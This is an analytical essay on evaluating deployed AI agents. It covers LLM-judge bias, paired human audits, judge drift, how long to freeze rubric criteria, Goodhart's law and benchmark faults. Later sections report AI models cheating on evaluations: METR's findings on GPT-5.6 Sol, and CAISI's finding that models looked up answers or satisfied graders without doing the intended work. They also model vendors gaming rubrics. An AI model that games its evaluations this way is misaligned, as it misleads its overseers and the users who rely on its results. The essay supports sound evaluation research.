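The researcher also had judges score τ-bench conversations by two older agents, one built on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark's database check put the GPT-4o agent 9 points below the Claude agent on the retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, scored it 17.8 points higher, plus or minus about 6 points.

At least part of the reversal comes from a rule in the shop's written policy that an agent should not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. All of the Claude agent's conversations broke this rule, as did 43% of the GPT-4o agent's successful retail conversations. The benchmark does not count violations, but GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about 32% of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

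Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on what the retailer wanted. It misjudged which agent left the database in the correct state, but it was applying a rule from the policy. A retailer has to decide whether such a rule matters before it asks people to check the judge, or they may check it against the wrong standard. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of automated release decisions for customer-service agents, similarly found that satisfaction ratings bore little relation to whether the agent had completed the task. A judge that agreed with people about satisfaction could therefore still rank agents wrongly.

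### Why some failures are more convincing

Nobody has established why judges accept more failures from capable agents. Judges may use the amount of activity as a sign of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished, even if none of the actions changed the database. Giving a judge the full task specification did not help it separate real successes from false ones.

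But longer runs can also lower an agent's score. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. In that setting, a new version that took more steps could look worse while succeeding just as often.

Another explanation is that capable agents describe their work more persuasively. The coding study tested this by randomly varying whether the judge saw the agent's closing message alongside its patch. Showing the message changed how often judges accepted failed patches by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. This rules out a large average effect of the closing message, but not an effect of showing the judge the whole transcript.

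### Limits of the coding study

The reference tests are sometimes wrong too. The researcher asked another model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of disputed patches with access to the maintainers' solution. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of the 175 patches that failed them but were accepted by most judges. These disagreements were no more common for stronger agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain why judges accept more of the stronger agents' failed patches. But GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges. The researcher also prepared 489 patches for two people to review independently, but neither had labeled any when the revised paper appeared.

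The judges saw only the issue and the patch, so a judge that could run the code might make different errors. The agents also differed in more than capability, so the study can't show that greater capability causes more false acceptance, only that the two are associated. Outsiders can't yet check the calculations because the code and the individual verdicts are private. The plan that the researcher fixed in advance was also private. GPT-6 Sol, one of the three judges, also helped to design the study, analyse the data and write the paper.

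The derivation doesn't depend on any of this. If a judge's error rates differ between two versions, the judged comparison is biased, and reusing the old calibration divides that bias by J. One largely irreproducible study isn't enough to establish how often the error rates differ, or by how much.

### Why an anchor set cannot reveal the problem

The retailer's weekly check of 100 anchors can detect a change in the judge because the agent cannot affect the anchors. For the same reason, the check can't reveal a judging error that occurs only on transcripts from the agent's new version.

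Suppose all 100 anchors came from the old version, and the judge passes 30% of the old version's failures but 41% of the new version's. The anchors include none of the new version's failures, so the weekly check finds no changed verdicts. The retailer correctly concludes that the judge has not changed, but the comparison is still unfair because it favors the new version.

The retailer could add transcripts from the new version to the anchor set. But somebody would have to label them first, and those new labels would reveal the error.

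### A paired audit of current outputs

The coding study recommends auditing the comparison itself. The retailer would run both versions on the same requests, pick some of them at random, and have people decide whether each version succeeded. Raters should not know which version they are looking at. Because both versions get the same requests, an unusually hard batch doesn't count against only one of them.

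The retailer can use these labels alone, or combine them with the judge's verdicts on all the requests:

estimated difference = judged difference on all requests + average of (human difference − judged difference) on the audited requests

If the judge's scores show an overall gain of 4.2 points, but overstate the gain by 2.2 points on the audited requests, the corrected estimate is 2.0 points. Because the retailer chose the audited requests at random, this estimate is right on average, no matter how the judge's errors differ between versions. This would not be true if staff audited only the transcripts that looked suspicious.

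The judge's verdicts save little labelling. In simulated audits of 80 coding issues, the 95% interval for the difference was 14.9 points wide with reference labels alone. Adding the judge's verdicts with the formula above widened it to 19.8 points because they were so noisy. Giving them a smaller weight, chosen from the data, reduced the width to 14.2 points, about 5% narrower than with reference labels alone. For the web-browsing agents, the reduction was 13%.

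This is because two close versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails show which is better, and for the coding issues, the judges were less accurate on those tasks.

The study's own example shows what an audit costs. Suppose two versions get different results on 25% of tasks and their success rates differ by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would have to label this many tasks, each for both versions:

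| What the evaluator wants to know | Labels alone | With a fairly informative judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is better on a fixed pool of 300 tasks | 217 | 202 |
| Which version is better on a fixed pool of 500 tasks | 305 | 276 |
| Which version will be better on future tasks | 778 | 613 |

The retailer cares about future requests. By the same formula, detecting a true gain of 2 points from labels alone would take about 4,900 requests, or more than two years at forty a week. An audit of 80 requests could still reveal a large decline, or show that a judged gain of 15 points was mostly error. But if the audit finds a gain of 2 points, give or take 7, the retailer should accept that it can't tell the versions apart rather than fall back on the judge's more precise figure. Public rankings have the same problem. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026)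 examined three agent benchmarks and found that the evidence often could not settle which of two closely ranked agents was better.

The vendor's fee depends on a single version reaching 85%, not on a comparison between two. To score a single version, Ameur and colleagues recommend giving every run a known chance of human review and using the reviewed runs to correct the overall score. On their four-agent benchmark, this kept the bias below 0.3 points. They also tried measuring the judge's error rates separately for 48 kinds of run, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. Even with 4,800 labels, about a fifth of the runs they wanted to score belonged to kinds with too few labels to calibrate. Random review of 12% of runs gave an average error of about 2 points and didn't require knowing which features of a run mislead the judge.

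Human raters make mistakes too. When two experts labelled the same AgentRewardBench runs, they agreed on 89% of them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an audit against human labels measures agreement with the raters, which is the same as correctness only if the raters are reliable. The retailer could have a second rater label some of the audited runs to measure how often its raters disagree.

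### Stale judges and the two meanings of "judge drift"

An unchanged judge can also become stale, meaning it loses accuracy because the cases have changed. If both versions of an agent face the new cases, the judge may make more mistakes about each version, which lowers J without favouring either.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift", but Li uses the same phrase for a change in the judge itself. The two problems need different checks. Old anchors can detect a change in the judge, but only labels on recent outputs can detect a stale judge. A firm that reads about "judge drift" in one paper and adopts the remedy from the other could monitor for the wrong problem.

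Kleinkop and colleagues tested two judge models on shopping-chatbot conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5 for qualities such as bias and toxicity. Each test covered 500 chatbot turns in sequence, and the mix of good and bad ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. Some judges kept their original prompt, while others had theirs periodically revised by software to fit the human ratings collected so far.

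The change reduced the revised judges' accuracy the most. In one kind of sequence, a judge with a repeatedly rewritten rubric was typically 0.36 points away from the human rating before the change and 1.10 points away just after it. The error reached 1.33 before later revisions brought it down to 0.44. The original prompt's error, estimated from the reported improvements, was about 0.8 before the change and 0.6 after it. The unrevised judges clearly got worse in only one of the three kinds of sequence.

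So the experiment is better evidence that fitting a judge closely to past cases makes it fragile than that unchanged judges lose accuracy over time. It also used a single set of conversations and supplied the human ratings immediately, whereas a retailer would get them late and for only some conversations. By the end, every revised configuration again outperformed the original prompt. But each revision changed the judge, so a retailer that kept its judge accurate this way would no longer have the fixed judge it had promised the vendor.

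## How long should criteria stay frozen?

The retailer reviews the agent every thirteen weeks, so it freezes its criteria for that long. It could instead revise them every four weeks or leave them unchanged for years.

When criteria change often, an agent can spend much of its time not yet adapted to them. Suppose the vendor needs three weeks to adapt the agent to new criteria and test it. If the criteria change every four weeks, the agent is ready for only one week in four. With a quarterly freeze it is ready for ten weeks in 13, and with a yearly freeze for 49 in 52. Short freezes also leave less evidence under each version. At a pass rate of 85%, the standard error is 2.8 points after four weeks (160 runs), compared with 1.6 points after a full quarter. Each revision also requires someone to write the new criteria, test the grading code and relabel the anchor transcripts.

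All of these costs fall as the freeze gets longer, but the vendor has more time to find ways of passing that don't help customers, and the retailer's needs have more time to diverge from what it wrote down.

### Goodhart's law and gaming

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any target. The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who said that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

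If the retailer's rubric requires the amount, the payment method and the expected date, a vendor could add a template with all three to every reply, even when the customer asked about something else. The agent would pass more often without explaining anything more clearly.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this kind of gaming. An agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent responds partly to the principal's real aims and partly to the score, where λ is the weight on the score. If λ is above zero, the agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out.

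Suppose that refund accuracy and courtesy matter equally, that each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the retailer scores only refund accuracy. With λ at one half, the agent behaves as though courtesy were worth half as much as accuracy, so it spends 80% of its effort on refunds and 20% on courtesy, when an even split would be best. Its score is 26% higher than with an even split, but total quality is 5% lower.

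The conclusion follows quickly if the score influences the agent and the evaluation misses something important. The model doesn't determine how large λ is for any real agent, or how quickly a vendor finds the gaps. But vendors usually find gaps by trying things and looking at the scores, so a freeze that spans ten releases gives them more chances to do this than one that spans two.

Revising the criteria forces the vendor to look for a new gap to exploit, which is a smaller benefit than people sometimes expect. The gaming can continue because the new rubric will leave something out too.

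A rubric can also become incomplete as the agent gains tools. Wang and Huang assume that every tool adds at least one quality worth checking, and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent used the result of one correctly in the next. If every pair counts, four tools bring at least ten qualities and eight tools at least 36. Eight checks that covered most of what mattered with four tools would cover less than a quarter of it with eight. The count is assumed, not measured, but it suggests tying the length of a freeze to how much the vendor adds to the agent as well as to the calendar.

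### The performance paradox

A measure can also stop being useful because everyone does well on it. In 1994 Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described how organisations keep replacing their performance measures as the old ones stop separating good performers from bad. American companies, for example, moved from market share in the late 1960s to earnings per share in the mid-1970s and return on equity in the early 1980s. The new measures tended to correlate only weakly with the old ones. Meyer and Gupta called this the performance paradox, because organisations seemed to stay in control without settling what performance was.

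Scores can bunch together for several reasons. People may really improve, as baseball players did over the twentieth century while their batting averages grew closer together. They may learn to raise the measure without improving. Organisations may get better at choosing whom to employ, so that no weak performers are left to measure. Organisations may also suppress differences that embarrass them. Meyer (2010), in *The running down of performance measures*, argues that people change their behaviour in response to a measure in ways that make it less able to distinguish good performance from bad.

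The retailer can't tell from the scores alone which of these has happened. If the agent passes "explained clearly" in 99% of runs, it may have learned to explain things, or the vendor may have found the template. Reading a few dozen transcripts would usually reveal which, and this matters because only the second case shows that the criterion is faulty.

A criterion may be worth keeping even when it no longer distinguishes between agents. If every vendor's agent verifies the customer's identity in nearly every run, testing for this cannot help the retailer choose between vendors. But the retailer still needs to know if an agent stops verifying identity, and a vendor that no longer had to pass the test might drop the step to save time. The retailer can keep the test as a minimum requirement for years while revising the criteria it uses to compare agents.

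Old and new measures correlate only weakly, so when criteria are revised, a vendor that came first under the old ones might come anywhere under the new ones, even if both sets are reasonable. Public bodies have the further problem that people disagree about their purpose. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) recommends assessment systems that can handle several contested indicators and balance the pressure the measures exert.

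### The case for keeping the weights uncertain

If gaming the criteria depends on knowing them, the retailer might keep some of them secret. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they did not know which part the examiners would test.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) analyses when this works. In the model, an agent does two tasks, and the agent knows which is easier but the principal doesn't. The principal wants a reasonable amount of both. It announces two pay schedules, one favouring each task, and commits to choosing between them at random after the agent has done the work.

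Suppose the vendor can spend 100 hours improving the accuracy of its refunds or the clarity of its explanations. An hour on accuracy earns 1.1 points and an hour on clarity earns 1 point, but only the vendor knows this. The fee is a dollar per weighted point.

| The vendor's choice | Known weights, 50/50 | Draw gives accuracy 90% | Draw gives accuracy 10% | Average over the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
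| All 100 hours on accuracy | $55.00 | $99.00 | $11.00 | $55.00 |
| 50 hours on each | $52.50 | $54.50 | $50.50 | $52.50 |

With known weights, the vendor spends all its time on accuracy because that pays $2.50 more. With the random draw, the same choice could leave it with $11. A vendor that dislikes risk would work on both, giving up $2.50 on average to be sure of at least $50.50.

Secrecy costs the principal money, because a risk-averse vendor will charge more to accept an uncertain fee. Ederer and colleagues consider only schemes in which pay rises linearly with each measure. They prove that some transparent scheme beats random weights if the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if it isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal doesn't much need a balance between them. Random weights beat every such transparent scheme in certain limiting cases,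 for example when the tasks differ little in difficulty.

The conflict with notice is limited because the vendor knows both schedules from the start, including every criterion and every possible weight. It doesn't know only the result of a draw that hasn't happened yet. The retailer could tie the draw to a public lottery so that neither company could influence it.

Drawing the weights by lottery is very different from letting a manager choose them after seeing the results. Ederer and colleagues note that leaving the choice to the principal's discretion would give the agent a similar incentive to balance its work. But it would also let a manager who prefers agent A pick the weights under which A wins. The lottery keeps the incentive without that discretion, though the vendor may still complain that luck decided part of its fee. The retailer should also publish the score under both schedules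 each quarter, since otherwise nobody could compare two quarters with different draws.

The method probably doesn't suit AI vendors. A large company with hundreds of similar contracts would win some draws and lose others, so it has little reason to fear any one of them. The draw would also have little effect on a model in training, because the usual methods maximise average reward, and the averages over the draw in the table equal the payments under known 50/50 weights.

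The retailer already uses a safer version of Bentham's examination. It publishes the criteria but draws forty new requests every week, so the vendor knows the criteria in advance but not the requests.

### Fixed reward models in training

Developers face the same choice when they train a model, except that the model may go through thousands of rounds of feedback in a few days. Many use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. The first model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

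Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 the effects of training for too long against a fixed reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers against the smaller models. Both models' scores rose at first, but after a while the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

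For one method, generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from those the original model would have given, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back where it started when d is 10. Larger reward models and more training data moved the peak further out.

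Later researchers found ways to postpone the decline. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that combining several reward models reduced the problem considerably. But in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model.

In these experiments, the reward model becomes less reliable with more optimisation against it, regardless of how many weeks pass. A vendor that tunes its agent once a quarter does little optimisation against the retailer's judge, so the criteria could probably stay fixed for a long time. If the vendor trained the agent every night on the judge's verdicts, it might exploit the judge's weaknesses before the first monthly meeting. The retailer should therefore find out how the vendor uses the scores before agreeing to a long freeze.

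### Replacing criteria that every answer meets

Several training methods from 2026 revise the rubric as the model improves. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose one that changes the rubric as little as possible. They train a small model to write video scripts, and a judge scores each script against three to eight criteria.

For each request, the model writes eight scripts, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get full marks on a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and has no influence on what the model learns. The method then works as follows:

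- Only a criterion on which all eight scripts have full marks can be replaced. One that they all fail stays, because it may describe something the model still has to learn.
- A second model, GPT-5.4, compares the eight scripts and writes up to three new criteria for differences in quality that the rest of the rubric misses. Each has the same maximum score as the criterion it replaces.
- The judge scores the same eight scripts on the new criteria. All other criteria and scores stay as they were.

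In one case, all eight scripts included everything the request asked for. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got full marks, while another got zero because its ghost turned out to stand for a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Before training, the model averaged 63.7 out of 100 on 596 test requests. Training with a fixed rubric for each request raised the average to 72.0, while training with the revised rubrics raised it to 75.8. Criteria that penalised a flaw worked better than criteria that rewarded a strength, which raised the average to 74.0. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from the revised method in 38 pairs and the one from the fixed method in 13.

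Revising criteria can lower scores. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that also change the rubric during training, and these scored 1.2 and 1.6 points lower than the matching fixed rubric. This may be because they lack the rule that protects criteria that are still useful, but they differ in other ways too.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the original rubrics and scored the test, so the improvement could partly reflect its own preferences. The students' choices and those of a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, make this less worrying. The experiments tested written text, not agents that take actions for customers. Other methods of this kind may be riskier. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) warns that when a rubric and a model evolve together, they can reinforce each other's errors and become dependent on one evaluator.

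Tian and colleagues used the same twelve test criteria for every model and every method. If the criteria had changed, the 3.8 points would not have shown that revision helped. A vendor can therefore revise its training rubric as often as it likes, as long as the retailer's criteria don't change with it.

The replacement rule could help the retailer choose what to revise when a freeze ends, but new criteria can also stop distinguishing between scripts. Of 846 replacements that had restored a difference between scripts and appeared again later in training, about a quarter had already returned to full marks for all eight scripts.

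### A deployed interviewer and two reviewers

How often to revise the criteria depends partly on how quickly things change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a preliminary working paper, estimate this for Zara, an agent in daily use that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between late March and late August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in fourteen batches, roughly one a fortnight. They scored each interview on nine groups of checks, including the structure of the conversation, delays and frozen video. The main index is the average of the nine, in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

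Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 SD below A's. Batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in interview scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

Reviewer B's lower scores hid an improvement in the agent. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43%), which alone lowered the batch's average by about 0.34 SD. The agent had improved by roughly the same amount since B started, so the raw scores showed almost no trend (0.002 SD a month). Because both reviewers had scored parts of the same batches, Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap between the reviewers' scores and remove it. The adjusted index rose by 0.53 SD between the end of March and 10 August.

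A single correction for strictness would not have been enough. B was 1.40 SD stricter than A about delays but hardly differed from A on whether the video froze. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of recordings, compared with A's 5.0%. The rate of critical failures also moved differently from the index, rising from 2.8% to 6.3% in early May and then falling to 2.5%.

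### Evidence that goes out of date after about five weeks

Zhang and Esposito then estimated how much the agent's reliability changed for reasons the firm had not recorded. They let the index jump by any amount on the three dates when the firm released a new version. The remaining movement still had a standard deviation of 0.086 SD a week.

Movement of this kind adds up as a variance. If q is the variance of one week's movement and P the variance left after the latest evaluation, the uncertainty after s weeks is

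standard deviation = √(P + q × s)

Here q is 0.086², or about 0.0074. The uncertainty reaches 0.18 SD after four weeks without an evaluation and 0.25 SD after eight. After about five weeks it passes 0.20 SD, the size of the largest change in the index around any release, so the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had occurred.

The estimate is imprecise because fourteen batches are too few to measure a variance well. The 95% interval for the weekly movement corresponds to a horizon of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the movement came from a single jump at the end of May, seven weeks after the latest release, and without that jump the estimated movement falls to zero. So the five-week figure describes how wrong the firm could have been if it had trusted its own records, but it is not a general rate at which evidence about agents decays.

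Zhang and Esposito can't determine what caused the jump. The firm may have changed a setting without logging it, or the supplier of the underlying model may have updated the model without renaming it. A change in the interviews may also have contributed, since software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. If both reviewers gradually became more lenient, the adjusted scores would rise in the same way. The gap between the reviewers was also not quite constant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across batches.

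Complaints provide some independent evidence. The number of support tickets about interviews stayed about the same while the firm's number of interviews roughly doubled. Relative to tickets about technical issues, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month. The study has no comparison group, so Zhang and Esposito don't claim that evaluating the agent made it better.

The firm also tested unreleased versions, and reviewers gave each recording an overall mark out of 10 alongside the checklist. On these versions, the average mark fell from 8.5 to 3.9 within a few weeks, while scores on the nine groups of checks barely changed. Something had gone badly wrong that no item on the checklist described. A retailer that freezes its criteria for a long time could also ask reviewers for an overall mark, without tying the vendor's fee to it. If that mark and the scored criteria start to diverge, the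 criteria are probably missing something.

### How often to measure

An estimate of q also helps to decide how often to evaluate. Suppose each evaluation costs c dollars and the retailer evaluates every h weeks, so it spends c/h a week. Uncertainty grows from about zero to q × h between evaluations and averages half of that. If κ is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty, through decisions based on a wrong picture of the agent, the total weekly cost is

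c/h + κ × q × h/2

The first term falls as h gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives the formula that Zhang and Esposito derive:

h* = √(2c / (κq))

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evaluation costs $2,000, κ is $10,000 and q is 0.04. Then 2c is 4,000, κq is 400, and h* is √(4,000/400), or about 3.2 weeks.

| Weeks between evaluations | Evaluation, per week | Uncertainty, per week | Total |
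|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $400 | $1,400 |
| 3.2 | $625 | $640 | $1,265 |
| 6 | $333 | $1,200 | $1,533 |
| 13 | $154 | $2,600 | $2,754 |

The cost changes little near the minimum, so a retailer that chose a convenient four weeks would lose almost nothing. Waiting a whole quarter would more than double the cost.

Zhang and Esposito do not calculate a best interval for micro1 because they don't know the cost of a batch or the value of κ. With the same hypothetical costs, their estimate of q would give a best interval of 7.4 weeks, and the ends of the 95% interval for q would give about 15 and 3.5 weeks. The formula also treats each evaluation as nearly exact, so the best interval is somewhat shorter if the batches are small and noisy.

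An evaluation is worth doing only if somebody will act on it. In Zhang and Esposito's model, evaluation has no value when its findings can't affect repairs. At micro1, findings arrived about every two weeks, but the firm released new versions only three times in five months. If the refund agent's vendor releases once a quarter and the retailer can't intervene in between, evaluating every three weeks would mostly reveal problems the retailer can't do anything about until the next release.

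### From measuring to revising

The formula sets how often to score the agent, not how often to change the criteria. The estimate of q depends on the criteria staying the same, so Zhang and Esposito assume that the rubric and the reviewers' understanding of it were stable throughout. Otherwise, they could not have distinguished a change in the agent from a change in the standard.

The same reasoning can extend to revising the criteria, but this is an inference, not a result of theirs. Let C be the full cost of a revision, including the vendor's time to adapt and the loss of comparability. Let Q be the variance that each week adds to the gap between the criteria and what the retailer now wants. The best interval between revisions is then √(2C / (κQ)) weeks. If a revision costs $50,000 (25 times as much as an evaluation) and Q is 0.004 (a tenth of the earlier q), the best interval is 50 weeks.

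The best freeze is plausibly longer than the best gap between evaluations, because revising is usually much more expensive than measuring, and what a retailer wants from a refund agent probably changes more slowly than the agent does. The figure of 50 weeks is much less reliable, because nobody at the retailer knows Q, and κ may differ for this kind of error.

Gaming also fits the formula badly. The formula assumes that the gap is as likely to shrink as to grow in any week, whereas a vendor that is learning to exploit a rubric moves steadily in one direction. If the gap grows by g every week, its square averages g²H²/3 over a freeze of H weeks, and the best length becomes

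H = ∛(3C / (2κg²))

With the same costs and a g of 0.01 SD a week, the best freeze length is 42 weeks. If the vendor games the criteria twice as fast, it falls to about 27 weeks. But g may depend on H, because a vendor that expects the criteria to last longer gains more by studying their weaknesses. A very long freeze could therefore be a bad idea because it encourages more gaming.

### Three revision schedules

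Established measures follow very different schedules, depending on what they have to guard against.

The UK's Office for National Statistics calculates its consumer price index every month but updates the basket of goods and services it tracks once a year. Shopping habits change slowly, and shops gain nothing by gaming the index, so the annual update only has to keep the basket in line with what people buy.

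Models tested on LiveBench, a public test of language models launched in 2024, may have seen its questions during training. Its creators therefore planned at launch to add and update questions every month. They also planned to introduce harder tasks over time so that the test could still distinguish between better models. New questions of the same kind need not change what the test rewards, but harder tasks make scores from different releases difficult to compare.

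Medicare has to give insurers time to adapt to changes in its annual star ratings. It adopted the outlier rule more than three years before the first ratings that used it. Insurers may well need that long if they have to change how hospitals and doctors work, but the vendor of a refund agent can usually respond in weeks.

The retailer's situation most resembles that of the price index, with the added risk of gaming. It could score the agent every three or four weeks, draw new requests each time, and keep the criteria for about a year, announcing any revision at least three weeks before it takes effect. The quarterly review would then compare four periods under the same criteria. If the vendor trains the agent on the judge's verdicts or keeps giving it new tools, the retailer would do better to start by freezing the criteria for two quarters.

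## When should criteria change before the period ends?

The retailer plans to keep its criteria for about a year, but at some point an employee will probably read a transcript and notice that a criterion is wrong or an important one is missing. Careful drafting makes such mistakes less likely but can't rule them out, because people discover part of what they want by looking at the agent's work.

### Criteria drift

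*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for a change in what evaluators count as good that is prompted by the outputs they see. In the study, nine developers used a tool called EvalGen to evaluate a language model that extracted names from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria, which the developers could edit, and then wrote several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile the developers marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

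Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two began by requiring that every extracted name be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most be.

Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. Grading first helped the two developers who tried it, but people kept refining their criteria afterwards. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because they depended on the particular outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs.

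The study was small, with sessions of about an hour and nothing at stake. It is also unclear whether the developers changed "every" to "most" because they learned that their first requirement was unreasonable, or only to match what the model happened to do. If a retailer did the latter, its agent's behavior would in effect determine the standard used to judge it.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked dietitians, mathematics teachers and lay users to write criteria for a chatbot's answers, once after reading only the question and again after reading three answers. Many of the later criteria responded to errors or gaps in the answers. One dietitian ruled out two diets after an answer recommended them. But people also began to require things the answers already did, such as using bullet points or an encouraging tone.

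Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners discover criteria in the same gradual way. One practitioner wondered whether the list would ever be exhaustive. The two research teams share members, so this study is not fully independent confirmation.

A score can change even when the criterion hasn't. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Individual ratings were so inconsistent that a person's rating would have had to move by more than 4.4 points to be good evidence of a real change of mind. Despite the paper's title, this looks more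 like noise than a moving standard. A manager who reads a transcript in week six and feels it should have failed may just be judging more strictly that day.

The retailer should therefore do most of its exploratory work before the freeze begins, by running the agent unscored for a few weeks and reading the transcripts. After that, it can keep a list of ideas for the next revision. A good new question isn't enough reason to change the criteria sooner.

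### Tests that failed correct work

Sometimes the evidence against a criterion is much stronger. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that supplied the reference tests in the study of twenty pairs of agents, was the product of careful checking. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious faults:

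- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a detail that the problem did not specify, such as a particular name for a new function. Correct solutions therefore failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the problem had not asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. But OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too lenient. A correction based on this audit alone would mostly raise scores, as the retailer's would if its staff reviewed only the failures.

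OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of re-grading them, partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Removing the faulty tests would not have fixed this contamination.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The Decoder describes a broken task in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

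The engineers in this audit also found the opposite error, judging that 9.4% of tasks had tests so thin that incomplete work could pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so if 30% of tasks are broken, those models must have been passing at least a third of the broken ones. A full re-grade could therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it.

OpenAI has an interest in these findings because its models are among those scored, and it began the first audit after progress on the benchmark had slowed. But if a test contradicts its own instructions, it is wrong regardless of who benefits from correcting it.

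### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). R&D World lists the estimates METR got by treating the runs with cheating in three different ways.

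| Runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that leaving out the disputed runs discarded data from some of the most informative tasks. Leaving them out is therefore less neutral than it may sound. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

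Because METR already had a rule for cheating, nobody could choose how to treat it after seeing the three numbers. The rule settled which number was official, but METR published all three and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. New evidence can therefore be a reason to withhold a verdict even when the criteria don't change. The retailer could reserve the right to do this if it can't establish which runs are genuine and those runs would decide whether the agent passes.

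### How CAISI revised its rules

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that AI models had cheated in its past evaluations. Hamin and Edelman (2025), writing for CAISI, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. Some models looked up answers, while others satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended work. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on two benchmarks and at least 4.8% on a third.

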